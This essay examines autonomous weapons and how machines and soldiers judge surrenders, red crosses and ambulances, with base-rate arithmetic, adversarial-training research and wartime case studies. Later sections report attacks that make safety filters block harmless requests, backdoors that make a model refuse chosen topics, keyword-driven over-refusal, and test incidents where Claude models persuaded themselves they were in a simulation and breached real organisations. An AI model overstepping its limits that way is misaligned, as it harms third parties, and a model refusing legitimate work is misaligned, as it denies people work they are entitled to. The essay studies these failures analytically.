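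A robot could be required to be as reliable as real soldiers, who are sometimes careless, or as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or it could be required to be nearly perfect. Sparrow leaves the choice open. Arkin defends a standard of the first kind for identifying combatants, but his own argument about risk seems to count against that standard. Soldiers make some of their mistakes because they are afraid of being killed, and people forgive them partly for that reason. That excuse would not apply to a robot that made just as many mistakes.

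Sparrow is also undecided about weapons on what he calls a "long leash", which may loiter for days and choose targets that no person has looked at. He is more comfortable with a "tight leash", such as a torpedo fired by a commander who sees no sign of surrender. If the enemy surrenders while the torpedo is running, the result is a tragedy but not a crime. A sentry robot that stands at a gate for months and makes its own decisions is on a long leash, even though it never moves.

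### One man and two posts

Suppose a man walks towards an armed sentry robot at dusk with his hands raised. The camera shows a loose coat and no weapon. He may be a civilian looking for help, a soldier surrendering or a bomber.

Suppose first that the post behind the robot is empty. If the robot cannot tell whether the man is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the army to consider him one. Even if he is a soldier, his hands are up and he has done nothing hostile. If sparing him turns out to be a mistake, the army loses at worst a robot and some huts, and there is plenty of time. The robot should tell him to stop and lie down, then call an operator, and keep holding fire if nobody answers. A simple rule would be enough, such as John Canning's, which Sparrow discusses, under which a robot fires only at people who are firing. The army would lose some machines to tricks, and the main difficulty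 for the man would be that nobody was there to take him prisoner.

In a variant of this case, 60 soldiers are asleep in a barracks 150 metres behind the robot, and the man's coat and gesture are the same. A bomber has more reason to approach a full barracks than an empty post, but so does a soldier who wants someone to accept his surrender, so the man's destination is weak evidence of his intent. The main change is in how much harm a wrong decision could do. Canning's rule no longer works, because a bomber does not open fire before he detonates.

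On Schmitt's approach, the danger to the 60 soldiers could make it reasonable to fire on weaker evidence than would be needed at the empty post. A critic of hardening will object that the man's life then depends on whether soldiers are asleep behind a fence, which he may not know and cannot change. A commander will answer that he is responsible for the 60 soldiers, who had no say either. Both objections are serious, and the treaty text does not resolve the disagreement.

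The law does require the army to do whatever is feasible before it makes that choice. At 1.5 metres a second, the man needs 100 seconds to walk from the robot to the barracks. In that time the robot can order him to stop, wake the soldiers so that they take cover, and get someone to look through its camera. It can also stand next to him while he opens his coat. Arkin's point therefore largely holds even when the barracks is full, because the robot can do the most dangerous part of the search and people nearby can then take the man prisoner.

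If the army had placed the robot at the barracks door, the robot would have almost no time to decide, and the army would have a stronger argument that the robot had to fire. But the army would have created that emergency by placing the robot there. A lawyer reviewing such a system should therefore ask where the robot will stand before asking how certain its classifier must be.

If the man lies down, he has clearly surrendered. Sparrow would not allow the robot to use even a supposedly non-lethal weapon on him as long as he follows reasonable instructions. If he keeps walking, the robot has evidence about this man in particular, which is better than evidence about what other men have done at other gates. He has also ignored a warning, which makes his case similar to that of a hospital whose misuse continues after the warning deadline, although nobody has yet seen him do anything harmful.

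He may still be deaf, concussed or unable to understand the language. Many soldiers would shoot him somewhere between the robot and the barracks, and many lawyers would probably call that reasonable. How often those soldiers would kill someone harmless depends on what share of the people who keep walking are bombers, and the law gives no figure for that share.

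## Whether catching more fakes means attacking more real civilians

That share also determines how far an army can rely on a machine to detect fakes. Suppose, in an invented example, that an army's drones encounter 1,000 protective signals in a month, 10 of them fake. Their detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real signals. It therefore flags 8 fakes and about 20 real signals, so about 71% of the signals it flags are genuine. If the drones attacked everyone flagged, they would hit about 20 ambulances, families or surrendering soldiers to stop 8 deceivers.

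The detector classifies 98% of real signals correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because real signals outnumber fakes by 99 to 1. If 300 of the 1,000 signals were fake, the same detector would flag 240 fakes and 14 real bearers, so only about 6% of its flags would be wrong. If only 10 were fake but engineers cut the error rate on real signals to 0.2%, it would flag 8 fakes and about 2 real bearers.

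| Fakes among 1,000 signals | Error rate on real signals | Fakes flagged | Real bearers flagged | Chance that a flagged signal is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 8 | about 20 | 29% |
| 300 | 2% | 240 | 14 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8 | about 2 | 80% |

Only a lower error rate makes an ambulance crew safer. Anyone bearing a real protective sign has the same 2% risk of being wrongly flagged as fake whether 10 fakes are on the road or 300, although the army can more easily justify acting on a flag when there are 300.

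Setting the detector to flag signals more readily has the opposite effect. Suppose engineers do this without improving the detector, so that it catches 95% of fakes but also flags 10% of real signals. With 10 fakes on the road, it catches one or two more of them and flags about 79 more real bearers.

The army also has to estimate how many signals are fake, and it may do so just after an ambush. If commanders believe that 300 in 1,000 are fake when only 10 are, they will think each flag is 94% likely to be right when it is 29% likely.

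### When an attack would do less harm than a refusal

How sure the army should be depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a flagged signal is fake, W the harm of a wrongful attack and F the harm of a false refusal. If the drone attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p)W. If it refuses, the expected harm is pF. Attacking does less expected harm only when (1 − p)W is smaller than pF, which rearranges to:

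p > W / (W + F)

If a wrongful attack is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. The drone should refuse whenever there is more than about a 1% chance that the signal is real. None of the three cases in the table meets that standard. Meeting it would require both 300 fakes in 1,000 and the 0.2% error rate. The detector would then flag 240 fakes and one or two real bearers, so a flag would be right 99.4% of the time.

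The ratio of 100 to 1 is a choice, and changing it can change the answer. With 300 fakes and the 2% error rate, attacking does less harm if a wrongful attack is less than about 17 times as bad as a false refusal. With 10 fakes and the 0.2% error rate, it must be less than about four times as bad. People who disagree about hardening may accept the same error rates but disagree about how bad each error is, perhaps because one is thinking of an ammunition truck and the other of a bomb.

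The law requires more than this formula. Suppose a vehicle marked as an ambulance approaches a barracks where 60 soldiers are asleep. If it is real, it carries three people, and if it is a bomb, it will kill all 60 soldiers. If only lives count, the formula justifies an attack once the chance of a bomb exceeds 3/63, or about 4.8%, so it would justify attacking a vehicle that was 95% likely to be an ambulance. No plausible reading of the presumption of protection allows that. The law lets an attacker weigh civilian deaths against military advantage when civilians are near a lawful target, but it does not let the attacker target people who are probably civilians.

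The formula would also allow an army to attack without checking the target. If 995 of every 1,000 crosses were fake, that share alone would pass the 99% threshold, and no drone would need to examine a particular vehicle. But the law requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify each target. The formula also compares only attacking and refusing, and omits waiting to check. Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful attack does 100, and a delay that settles the question does 0.2. Even when a flag is right 99.4% of the time, attacking has an expected harm of about 0.6 and refusing about 1, so the army should wait and check.

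An army can still use the formula to reject settings. If an attack policy does more harm than it prevents by the army's own figures, the army's lawyers will struggle to call it reasonable. Failing this test is much stronger evidence against a policy than passing it is in the policy's favor.

### An enemy who decides whether to fake

In the examples so far, the number of fakes is fixed, but an enemy chooses how many to send. Suppose he gains G when the army believes a fake and loses L when it does not, compared with not faking at all. If the army disbelieves a share d of his fakes, he can expect (1 − d)G − dL from each one. This falls to zero when d equals G/(G + L), and above that rate he can expect a net loss from faking.

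If a faker gains as much from success (G) as he loses from failure (L), the army has to disbelieve half of his fakes to remove his incentive to fake. If he loses nine times as much as he gains, disbelieving one in ten is enough. Heavier penalties for faking therefore lower the suspicion an army needs, which also helps people with a real claim to protection.

An army with no detector would have to disbelieve real and fake signals at the same rate. If the enemy stood to lose as much from a failed fake as it would gain from a successful one, the army could deter faking only by disbelieving half of all signals, including those from real ambulances. With the detector that catches 80% of fakes and flags 2% of real signals, the army could act on five of every eight flags and disbelieve half the fakes but only about 12 of 990 real signals. If the enemy stood to lose nine times what it would gain,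 the army could act on one flag in eight and disbelieve two or three of the 990.

The enemy's loss from a failed fake, L, is often small. An uncrewed convoy risks only equipment, and a driver whom drones would hunt anyway loses little by painting a cross on his truck. If the enemy gains nine times as much from a successful fake as it loses from a failed one, the army has to disbelieve 90% of fakes to deter it. A detector that catches 80% cannot deter such an enemy, even if the army attacks everything the detector flags.

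Rare fakes pose a harder problem. With 10 fakes in 1,000 signals and the 2% error rate, only 29% of flagged signals are fake, far below the 99% threshold. The system should therefore honour every signal, including the 8 fakes it has flagged, and the people who sent those fakes go unpunished.

An enemy who understands this can send more fakes. With that detector, flags reach the threshold only when fakes outnumber real signals by 2.5 to 1, or about 2,475 fakes alongside 990 real bearers. An enemy with 300 trucks could therefore paint a cross on every one and lose none of them, which illustrates the compliance paradox.

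The army might announce that it will attack some flagged vehicles anyway. If the threat works, the enemy stops faking, and almost everyone the detector flags from then on is real. The army would have to keep attacking real medics, because if it stopped, the threat would lose credibility and the enemy would start faking again. By the army's own figures, each of those attacks would do more harm than good, and it would have every reason to think the people it was attacking were protected.

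Better detection reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. At the 0.2% error rate, flags reach the threshold when there is about one fake for every four real signals, or 248 fakes alongside 990 real bearers, so an enemy who sent 200 fakes would still go unpunished.

A better option is for soldiers to stop and search flagged vehicles instead of attacking them. A search delays a real crew by some minutes but still lets soldiers seize a faker's cargo. Suppose a needless search does a tenth of the harm of letting a fake through. Replacing W with the harm of the search gives a threshold of about 9%, which even the detector whose flags are right 29% of the time passes. The army could search all 28 flagged vehicles and catch 8 of the 10 fakes. Stopping vehicles further from its positions would also reduce what the enemy gains from a successful fake. Both measures need people on the ground, and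 the delay from a needless search can still kill a bleeding patient.

### What a harder classifier costs

In the most attractive row of the table, the error rate on real signals falls tenfold while the detector catches as many fakes as before. Engineers would like to achieve that without moving any threshold. Their main tool against printed patterns and similar tricks is adversarial training. An algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to each training image, choosing those most likely to cause a mistake, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers have known for years that this tends to make models worse at classifying unaltered images.

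Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under attack can be unavoidable in a simple setting where a classifier chooses between two labels. One cue indicates the right label 95% of the time. Many other cues are each only faintly related to the label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who can shift every faint cue slightly makes their average indicate the wrong label, and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. In this setting, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time in both conditions.

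A similar choice may arise with a military classifier. A large painted cross is a strong cue that small manipulations can't easily change, while the way a vehicle slows down near houses, or the number of people who gather around it, might be faint cues. An enemy can manipulate faint cues, so a hardened model gives them less weight. But a volunteer collecting wounded neighbours in a farm pickup can be recognised only by faint cues. Hardening could therefore reduce overall accuracy only slightly, with most of the added errors affecting people like him.

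The proof applies only to data with that structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Images from different categories that closely resemble each other are too rare to appear in standard test sets, so a model could in principle be both accurate and hard to fool. This is less reassuring for a model that must tell ambulances from trucks disguised as ambulances, because the enemy is working to produce such close resemblances.

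Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were few, especially with handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. Armies have little footage of improvised ambulances, so hardening might reduce accuracy on them less than is usually reported. This would need testing before anyone relied on it, because the benefit was weaker for photographs.

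Six years after that dispute, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that hardened image models were still less accurate on unaltered images. It compared 186 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test, or between 4 and 14 points when counting only exact matches of design. In the test built on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, hardened models correctly classified an average of 73% of unaltered images and 47% of images under attack.

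The gap is narrowing. The average accuracy of newly published hardened models on unaltered ImageNet photographs rose from about 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024. Bunzel's comparison includes no models newer than 2024. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a single model to withstand several strengths of manipulation. The model correctly classified 92% of small photographs when they were unaltered and 43% under the strongest attack. Giving unaltered images more weight in training improved this model slightly on both measures, but a larger model gained 0.4 points on unaltered images and lost 1.6 under the strongest attack.

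A similar pattern appears in video, which is more relevant to drones. In *FrameShield* (2025), software that looks for unusual events in footage became less accurate on unaltered video after adversarial training. Another training method recovered a little of that accuracy but made the software noticeably easier to fool on every dataset.

Researchers still disagree about whether they can avoid the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes it as one of the most important flaws of adversarial training but aims to raise both kinds of accuracy together, citing theoretical work suggesting that the conflict may not be inherent. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off hard to handle and lists several attempts to ease it. One of them, training on additional unlabelled images, might suit armed forces, which record far more drone footage than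 their analysts can label.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters when fakes are rare. With 990 real signals and 10 fakes, each percentage point added to the error rate on real signals means about 10 more real bearers are flagged, as many as there are fakes. A four-point loss of accuracy would mean about 40 more if it fell entirely on real signals, but it might fall elsewhere. Published accuracy figures average over every category in a test, so they also drop when a drone mistakes more tanks for lorries, an error that doesn't endanger medics.

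Adversarial training also doesn't help a system recognize that a red cross painted on an ammunition truck is fake, because the manipulations in these tests are pixel changes that people barely notice. Engineers still need extra evidence, such as a thermal image or a radio tag, to catch painted fakes, and using it need not reduce accuracy the way adversarial training does.

### Learning to ignore a change that matters

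Accuracy on unaltered images can also hide a different failure, in which a model misses a small change that alters an image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines this failure. Altering about 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into what any person would read as a 5, but a model that has learned to ignore changes of that size may still classify it as a 3.

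The researchers altered digits in this way, some with an algorithm and some by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. They checked how often models agreed with the people on images whose meaning had changed. In one set, an ordinary model agreed 51% of the time, while the hardened models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. The more strongly the researchers trained a model to resist small manipulations, the more real changes it missed.

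One model had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, its answer would stay the same under any change up to a fixed size. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that size, the model agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The guarantee was sound, so the model kept giving its old answer even after the right answer had changed.

The mistake came from measuring a manipulation by how much it changes the image, which is a poor guide to what the change means. Surrender is a worrying case. From a drone a few hundred metres away, a white cloth or a pair of raised hands may fill only a few dozen pixels, perhaps no more than a printed patch designed to deceive the software. A model trained to ignore any patch of that size could also ignore the cloth. It would then keep classifying the soldier as a combatant, which was correct before the surrender.

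This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used only handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task then had models that strongly resisted manipulation, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere as hardening improved. Training hardened models on slightly rotated and shifted digits partly helped. Their labels matched people's more often, though still less often than those of a model with no hardening. For a combat system, the equivalent might be to train on pairs of images that differ only in a raised hand or a white flag, so that the model learns which small changes it must not ignore.

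### Triggering a refusal on purpose

Staff officers may consult a language model before any drone takes off, and an enemy can try to make that model refuse too. Kwik noted in his Lieber Institute essay on countermeasures that an enemy could corrupt the models behind decision-support systems so that they give biased advice, or feed them text that draws out a particular answer. Experiments on civilian models suggest that refusals are easy to provoke.

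Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who try to make a safety filter block harmless requests. When the attacker knew the filter's internal workings, adding about 30 characters of innocuous-looking text to a user's requests made Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, block more than 97% of them. Without that knowledge, the best attacks on the same filter still succeeded about 87% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o was much more resistant and refused fewer than 16% of the requests.

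Zhang and colleagues' tests of two existing defences for the filters bear more directly on hardening. Both defences reduced the number of refusals an attacker could trigger, but the filters then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones. If hardening had the same effect on a combat AI, the system would recognise fewer than 30 of every 100 real ambulances as protected, and it would still spare some lawful targets that nobody had disguised.

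The comparison is limited because other researchers designed the two defences for the reverse problem, stopping attackers from getting unsafe requests past a filter, and because the models are old by current standards. A defence built to prevent false refusals might do better. GPT-4o's resistance is the more hopeful result, because it shows that one model can refuse far fewer harmless requests under attack than another. Zhang and colleagues suspected that better reasoning explained it but did not test this.

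Attack text that worked on Llama Guard 3 also worked 66% of the time on its predecessor, but less than 1% of the time on GPT-4o. An army that builds its planning tools on a public model therefore gives an enemy a similar model on which to practise attacks. The simplest precaution Zhang and colleagues recommend is for people to investigate any sudden rise in refusals. If a system began to refuse every target along one road, military staff could do the same, and leave the refusal criteria unchanged until they had investigated.

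Such a cluster might be hard to notice if the attacker is selective. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a model so that it refuses only requests about chosen harmless topics, or from a chosen group of users, and otherwise performs as well as before. A military model corrupted this way might refuse to help with targets in a single valley. General tests of refusals could easily miss this, and staff might mistake the refusals for sound legal caution.

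Models can also refuse wrongly when nobody is trying to trick them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer networks. Three language models refused 12.2% of the legitimate requests in these conversations. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same but contained none of those words. Users who said they had authorisation fared no better. A model that relies on words is easy to trick into refusing, and it will also fail to refuse when a report lists a real clinic under a grid reference and a code name. A model that judged what was at the location would be harder to trick and better at recognising the clinic.

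### When a system takes something real for a fake

Language models have also made the opposite error outside the laboratory, by treating real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident and explained that the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that in most cases the models acted on "a false belief about whether the environment was real".

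In some runs, the models had clear evidence that they were not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that in two of its four runs, the model noted that the target appeared genuine, then reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations* reports that Claude Mythos 5 at first recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it displayed the year 2026. A newer research model stopped by itself once it had worked out that the system it had entered was unrelated to the test.

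These incidents involved no protective signals, and people the models were supposed to trust had given them false information. Still, the incidents show how a strong initial assumption can outweigh good evidence. As in the base-rate example, the share of real systems matters, and the instructions had set it at zero. No amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, so a model will interpret each sign that a system is real as another convincing detail of the simulation.

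An officer could create the same conditions by telling a planning model that every ambulance in a sector is fake. The model might then treat a patient list, a hospital's radio traffic or a stretcher in the doorway as signs of a careful deception. If the officer instead told it that the enemy had used 3 fake ambulances among about 200 that week, the model could still treat the same evidence as a sign that an ambulance was real.

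## What happened when soldiers suspected a trick

Anthropic's models were breaking into computers, not choosing targets. No army is known to have published comparable records of a weapon that refuses to attack protected people, or figures from before and after someone hardened it. The nearest evidence is about soldiers who had to decide whether a white flag, a family car or an ambulance was genuine. Much of it comes from armies investigating their own troops, so it is a more reliable record of what soldiers said they believed than of what they actually believed.

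### A white cloth in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. The men were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. The Times of Israel's *Initial IDF probe* (2023) reports that a soldier saw them several dozen metres away and thought Hamas was luring his unit into a trap. He immediately opened fire and shouted "terrorists!" Two of the men died, and the third fled but was killed later.

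According to *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), commanders then ordered the troops to hold fire while they identified the third man. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard him shouting for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to him to come out. Two soldiers couldn't hear the order over the noise of a tank and shot him dead as he came out.

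Troops had already come across several signs of hostages in the area. On 10 December they found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at the mouth of a tunnel, next to a Hamas member's identity card, and thought it was bait. The same day, soldiers fighting for a building heard people inside calling "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a deception and engineers thought the building was rigged with explosives, so the unit pulled back and called in fire from tanks and helicopters. The hostages were inside but survived. On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the hostages would later die. Blue barrels of a kind troops had often seen in rigged areas stood nearby, and the army suspected another trap.

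Each of these judgments is understandable on its own. The IDF says the enemy had tried to lure soldiers into pits and rigged buildings, and an official quoted by the German broadcaster DW said Hamas fighters in the area wore civilian clothes. But the IDF's findings mention no earlier false white flag. The soldiers had learned to distrust cries for help and suspicious buildings, and one of them applied the same distrust to a white flag. Nobody connected the signs either, although one sign gave the number of hostages and three unarmed men walked into view the next day.

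The IDF's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths. The men were not moving threateningly and were holding up a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. He found no malice. IDF officials said the soldiers had violated the existing rules of engagement, according to The Washington Times (2023). Halevi ordered commanders to tell troops where hostages might be and show them photographs. He also instructed troops to take a moment to check before firing when there is no immediate threat. A Palestinian civilian holding a white flag would have to rely on that second instruction, because the first helps only hostages.

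### A taxi bomb and a family car

In Iraq, civilians were killed two days after a documented case of an attacker pretending to need help. On 29 March 2003, ten days into the American-led invasion, a taxi driver stopped near a US checkpoint outside Najaf and asked for help. When four soldiers walked over, the car exploded and killed them, according to DW's *Suicide Attack Claims Four Soldiers* (2003).

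On 31 March, soldiers of the same division fired on a Toyota packed with women, children and their belongings. The family showed no flag or emblem, so their only protective signal was that they looked like civilians, as the men in the taxi had. *U.S. Military Investigators Evaluating Civilian Checkpoint Deaths*, an official report of a military briefing the next day, reports seven dead. *Warning was not enough to save lives*, Branigan's eyewitness report for the Washington Post, reports ten, including five children who looked younger than five.

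Accounts of the warnings differ too. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the guards ordered the vehicle to stop, fired warning shots, fired into the engine and only then fired into the vehicle. RFE/RL quotes him as saying they "absolutely did the right thing". Branigan heard the company commander, Captain Ronny Johnson, give orders over the radio for a warning shot and then a shot into the radiator. Johnson grew more alarmed because he saw no response. After the cannon fire, he shouted at the platoon leader that the platoon leader had killed a family by not firing a warning shot soon enough. The platoon leader replied that he had fired two warning shots.

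Johnson said he had suspected a suicide bomber because every other vehicle had stopped and turned around when its driver saw the troops. Unlike the bombing two days before, this was evidence about the Toyota itself, but it was weak because a driver who hadn't noticed the soldiers, or didn't know what they wanted, would also have kept coming. Johnson's men were on edge from the bombing and from a day of mortar fire and attempts to get through their lines, so nobody can tell how much the bombing contributed.

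The army changed its checkpoint procedures after the taxi bomb but said it had kept the same rules of engagement. According to a report archived by Global Policy Forum, soldiers would order drivers and passengers out with their hands raised and search them. US officials said troops would kill civilians who approached with their hands in their pockets and ignored a shout and then a warning shot. These procedures demanded more of civilians, who had to understand what a foreign soldier wanted. After the deaths in the Toyota, Johnson ordered signs in Arabic telling people to stop well short of his vehicles. A sign gives an honest driver a better chance to show that he is harmless, and it gives soldiers more reason to suspect a driver who doesn't stop than they would have on an unmarked road.

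Before the signs were up, ten people, seven of them children, came down the same road carrying white flags. Johnson, who had just seen what he took for a bomber turn out to be a family, told his men to send them away. He changed his mind after a brief radio exchange, in which he heard that their house had been blown up and they were trying to reach relatives, and he let them walk around his position. They were on foot, which made them easier to believe than people in a car.

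### What the checkpoint figures can show

Shootings like the one near Najaf continued for years. For *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism went through the US military's Iraq war logs by hand and counted 681 civilians and 120 insurgents killed at checkpoints and in incidents involving convoys. Deaths of Iraqi soldiers and police brought the total to 832.

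The ratio of almost six civilians to one insurgent resembles the earlier example, in which most of the signals a detector flagged as fake were real. But it doesn't measure the share of wrong decisions, because one mistake about a family car can kill ten people, while a bomber may be alone. The logs also can't include attackers who stayed away because they feared being shot. Soldiers wrote the logs, and they had more reason to describe a dead civilian driver as an insurgent than to describe a dead insurgent as a civilian.

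The same logs record 22 civilian deaths of this kind in 2004 and nearly 300 in 2005. Soldiers may have become quicker to suspect people, but a worsening war could have caused the same rise by bringing more checkpoints, more traffic past nervous convoys and more real bombs. The totals also don't separate checkpoints that had clear signs from those that had none. Researchers would need to compare civilian and soldier deaths at both kinds of checkpoint to find out whether better procedures save civilians without getting more soldiers killed.

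Stricter obedience to the rules of engagement might not have saved many of these people. Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds* estimated that US forces had killed 94 civilians in questionable circumstances, though it had not verified every case. By October 2003 the military acknowledged that it had completed only five high-level investigations of alleged unlawful killings, and it found that soldiers had followed the rules in four of them. If those findings were right, the rules allowed the killings in those four cases.

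### The ambulances near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, a Palestine Red Crescent ambulance drove towards an Israeli ambush in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah in southern Gaza. According to Israel National News, the soldiers mistook its blinking red and blue lights for those of a Hamas police vehicle and fired. Two of the ambulance's crew died.

About an hour later more ambulances and a fire truck arrived, looking for the first crew. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) says that surveillance reported five vehicles approaching quickly and stopping near the troops, with people hurrying out. The deputy battalion commander assumed they were Hamas fighters coming to help the occupants of the first vehicle and ordered his men to fire. A quarter of an hour later, troops fired on a UN vehicle. Fifteen people died in the three shootings: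 eight Red Crescent workers, six from Gaza's Civil Defence and one from the UN.

The second shooting depended on the soldiers' earlier mistake of classifying the first ambulance as Hamas. Medics rushing to a colleague's ambulance that has gone silent behave much as fighters rushing to rescue comrades would, so after that mistake, the medics' arrival made them look like fighters too.

The IDF says that Hamas has repeatedly used ambulances to carry fighters and weapons, but its summary describes no earlier case of this on that road. The IDF also says that the troops let other ambulances through that night because they saw no threat in them. A general belief that Hamas abuses ambulances therefore can't explain the shootings by itself.

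The IDF also changed its account of what the soldiers saw. It first said that the vehicles had no headlights or emergency signals on. It withdrew this after a video from a dead medic's phone contradicted it, CBS News reports. The army then blamed poor night visibility. BreakingNews.ie's *Israeli probe into killings of Palestinian medics finds professional failures* reports the army's explanation that flashing lights were harder to see through night-vision goggles and on drones.

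Earshot and Forensic Architecture, two research groups that reconstruct events from sound and images, dispute this. Their report, *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026), combined a 3D model of the site with recordings, autopsy reports and interviews with both Red Crescent survivors. They concluded that the soldiers were not under fire and had a clear view of the vehicles' lights and markings from high ground. They counted at least 910 gunshots, 844 of them in the first five and a half minutes. By their analysis, soldiers then walked among the vehicles and shot several people at close range, including one medic from one to four metres away. The IDF says it found no evidence of executions.

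Earshot and Forensic Architecture also describe a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about findings that the army left out of its published summary. Commanders had told the unit to expect more ambulances in the area, and a reconstruction with the unit's commander showed that he could have seen the flashing lights.

An audio recording can't establish what a soldier believed. But poor visibility is less of an excuse the closer the shooter was, and if the reconstruction is right, a mistaken first impression can explain only part of what happened. It explains the attack on the UN vehicle even less well. The Washington Post's *IDF says ‘misunderstanding’ led to killings of Gaza emergency workers* cites the head of the military inquiry as saying that the unit had realised by then that it had killed unarmed paramedics.

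In April 2025 the IDF attributed the first two shootings to an "operational misunderstanding" and the third to a breach of orders. It dismissed the deputy commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded the brigade commander. It said it had also reinforced the protocols that call for caution around rescue crews. On 19 August 2026 the military opened a criminal investigation because the firing raised "a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct" (IDF, *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff*, 2026). The IDF says it identified six of the dead as Hamas members. The Red Crescent, the Civil Defence and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees reject the IDF's account.

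The investigation may show which explanation is right, but rights groups say Israel almost never holds its soldiers accountable, according to AP's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026). Eid Aziz, the Red Crescent's media director, said preventing the deaths would have mattered more than investigating them (Muller, *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks*, 2026).

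### Clearance that did not reach the shooters

The August decisions covered other attacks in which aid workers had arranged their movements with the army beforehand. Such an arrangement helps authenticate a vehicle, because it gives soldiers a reason besides its appearance to trust it.

In April 2024, Israeli forces killed seven employees of the charity World Central Kitchen. According to the IDF, troops had seen a gunman on one of the convoy's trucks and concluded from experience that Hamas had taken the convoy over. The charity had in fact hired armed guards but had not coordinated their presence with the army. Troops tracked the vehicles for about half an hour while officers tried to contact the charity. When they couldn't reach anyone, the army acted on its suspicion and struck. Muller notes that the charity's logo was on the vehicles' roofs, visible from the air. The military found serious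 failures in the process but no grounds for a criminal investigation.

An earlier case shows that even a cautious response can kill. In November 2023 a convoy from Médecins Sans Frontières waited at a checkpoint because word of its final approval had not reached the soldiers there. Its staff feared being caught on the road after dark and turned back, although the soldiers warned this could be dangerous. Other troops saw vehicles coming the wrong way along an evacuation route and fired warning shots. The IDF thinks ricochets or fragments from those shots may have killed two people.

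Better detection of fakes would not have saved two women who died in a building used by the same charity in February 2024. The troops who fired a shell at it were behind the building and couldn't see the sign on its front, and their information about the site was out of date. They feared that Hamas could watch and attack them from its windows. In January 2024, two medics died when an ambulance sent to rescue a five-year-old girl, Hind Rajab, came under fire, even though its journey had been coordinated with the army. The military said it opened a criminal investigation because of alleged failures in that coordination.

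### When the trick was real, or may have been

Past wars also include betrayals of trust that soldiers could cite when they next saw a flag or an ambulance. A US Army criminal investigation file in The Torture Database describes one in Iraq. After a firefight, an Iraqi soldier came out of a building with a white flag on the end of his weapon and the muzzle pointing up, as if to surrender. He then lowered the weapon and fired at the American convoy, whose members shot back and killed him. The account comes from the convoy's members. If it is accurate, staying behind cover and continuing to hold fire until he put the weapon down was a simple way for the soldiers to reduce the danger without distrusting the flag.

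The best-known British example is more doubtful. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, Lieutenant Jim Barry went forward to take a surrender after his men saw a white flag, and he and two of his soldiers died when shooting broke out. Some of the British called it treachery. Another explanation is that troops elsewhere didn't know about the truce and kept firing. The British still accepted the surrender of the Argentine garrison, more than 900 men, the next day. The two sides negotiated it first, which gave the British much better evidence than a white flag that the surrender was real.

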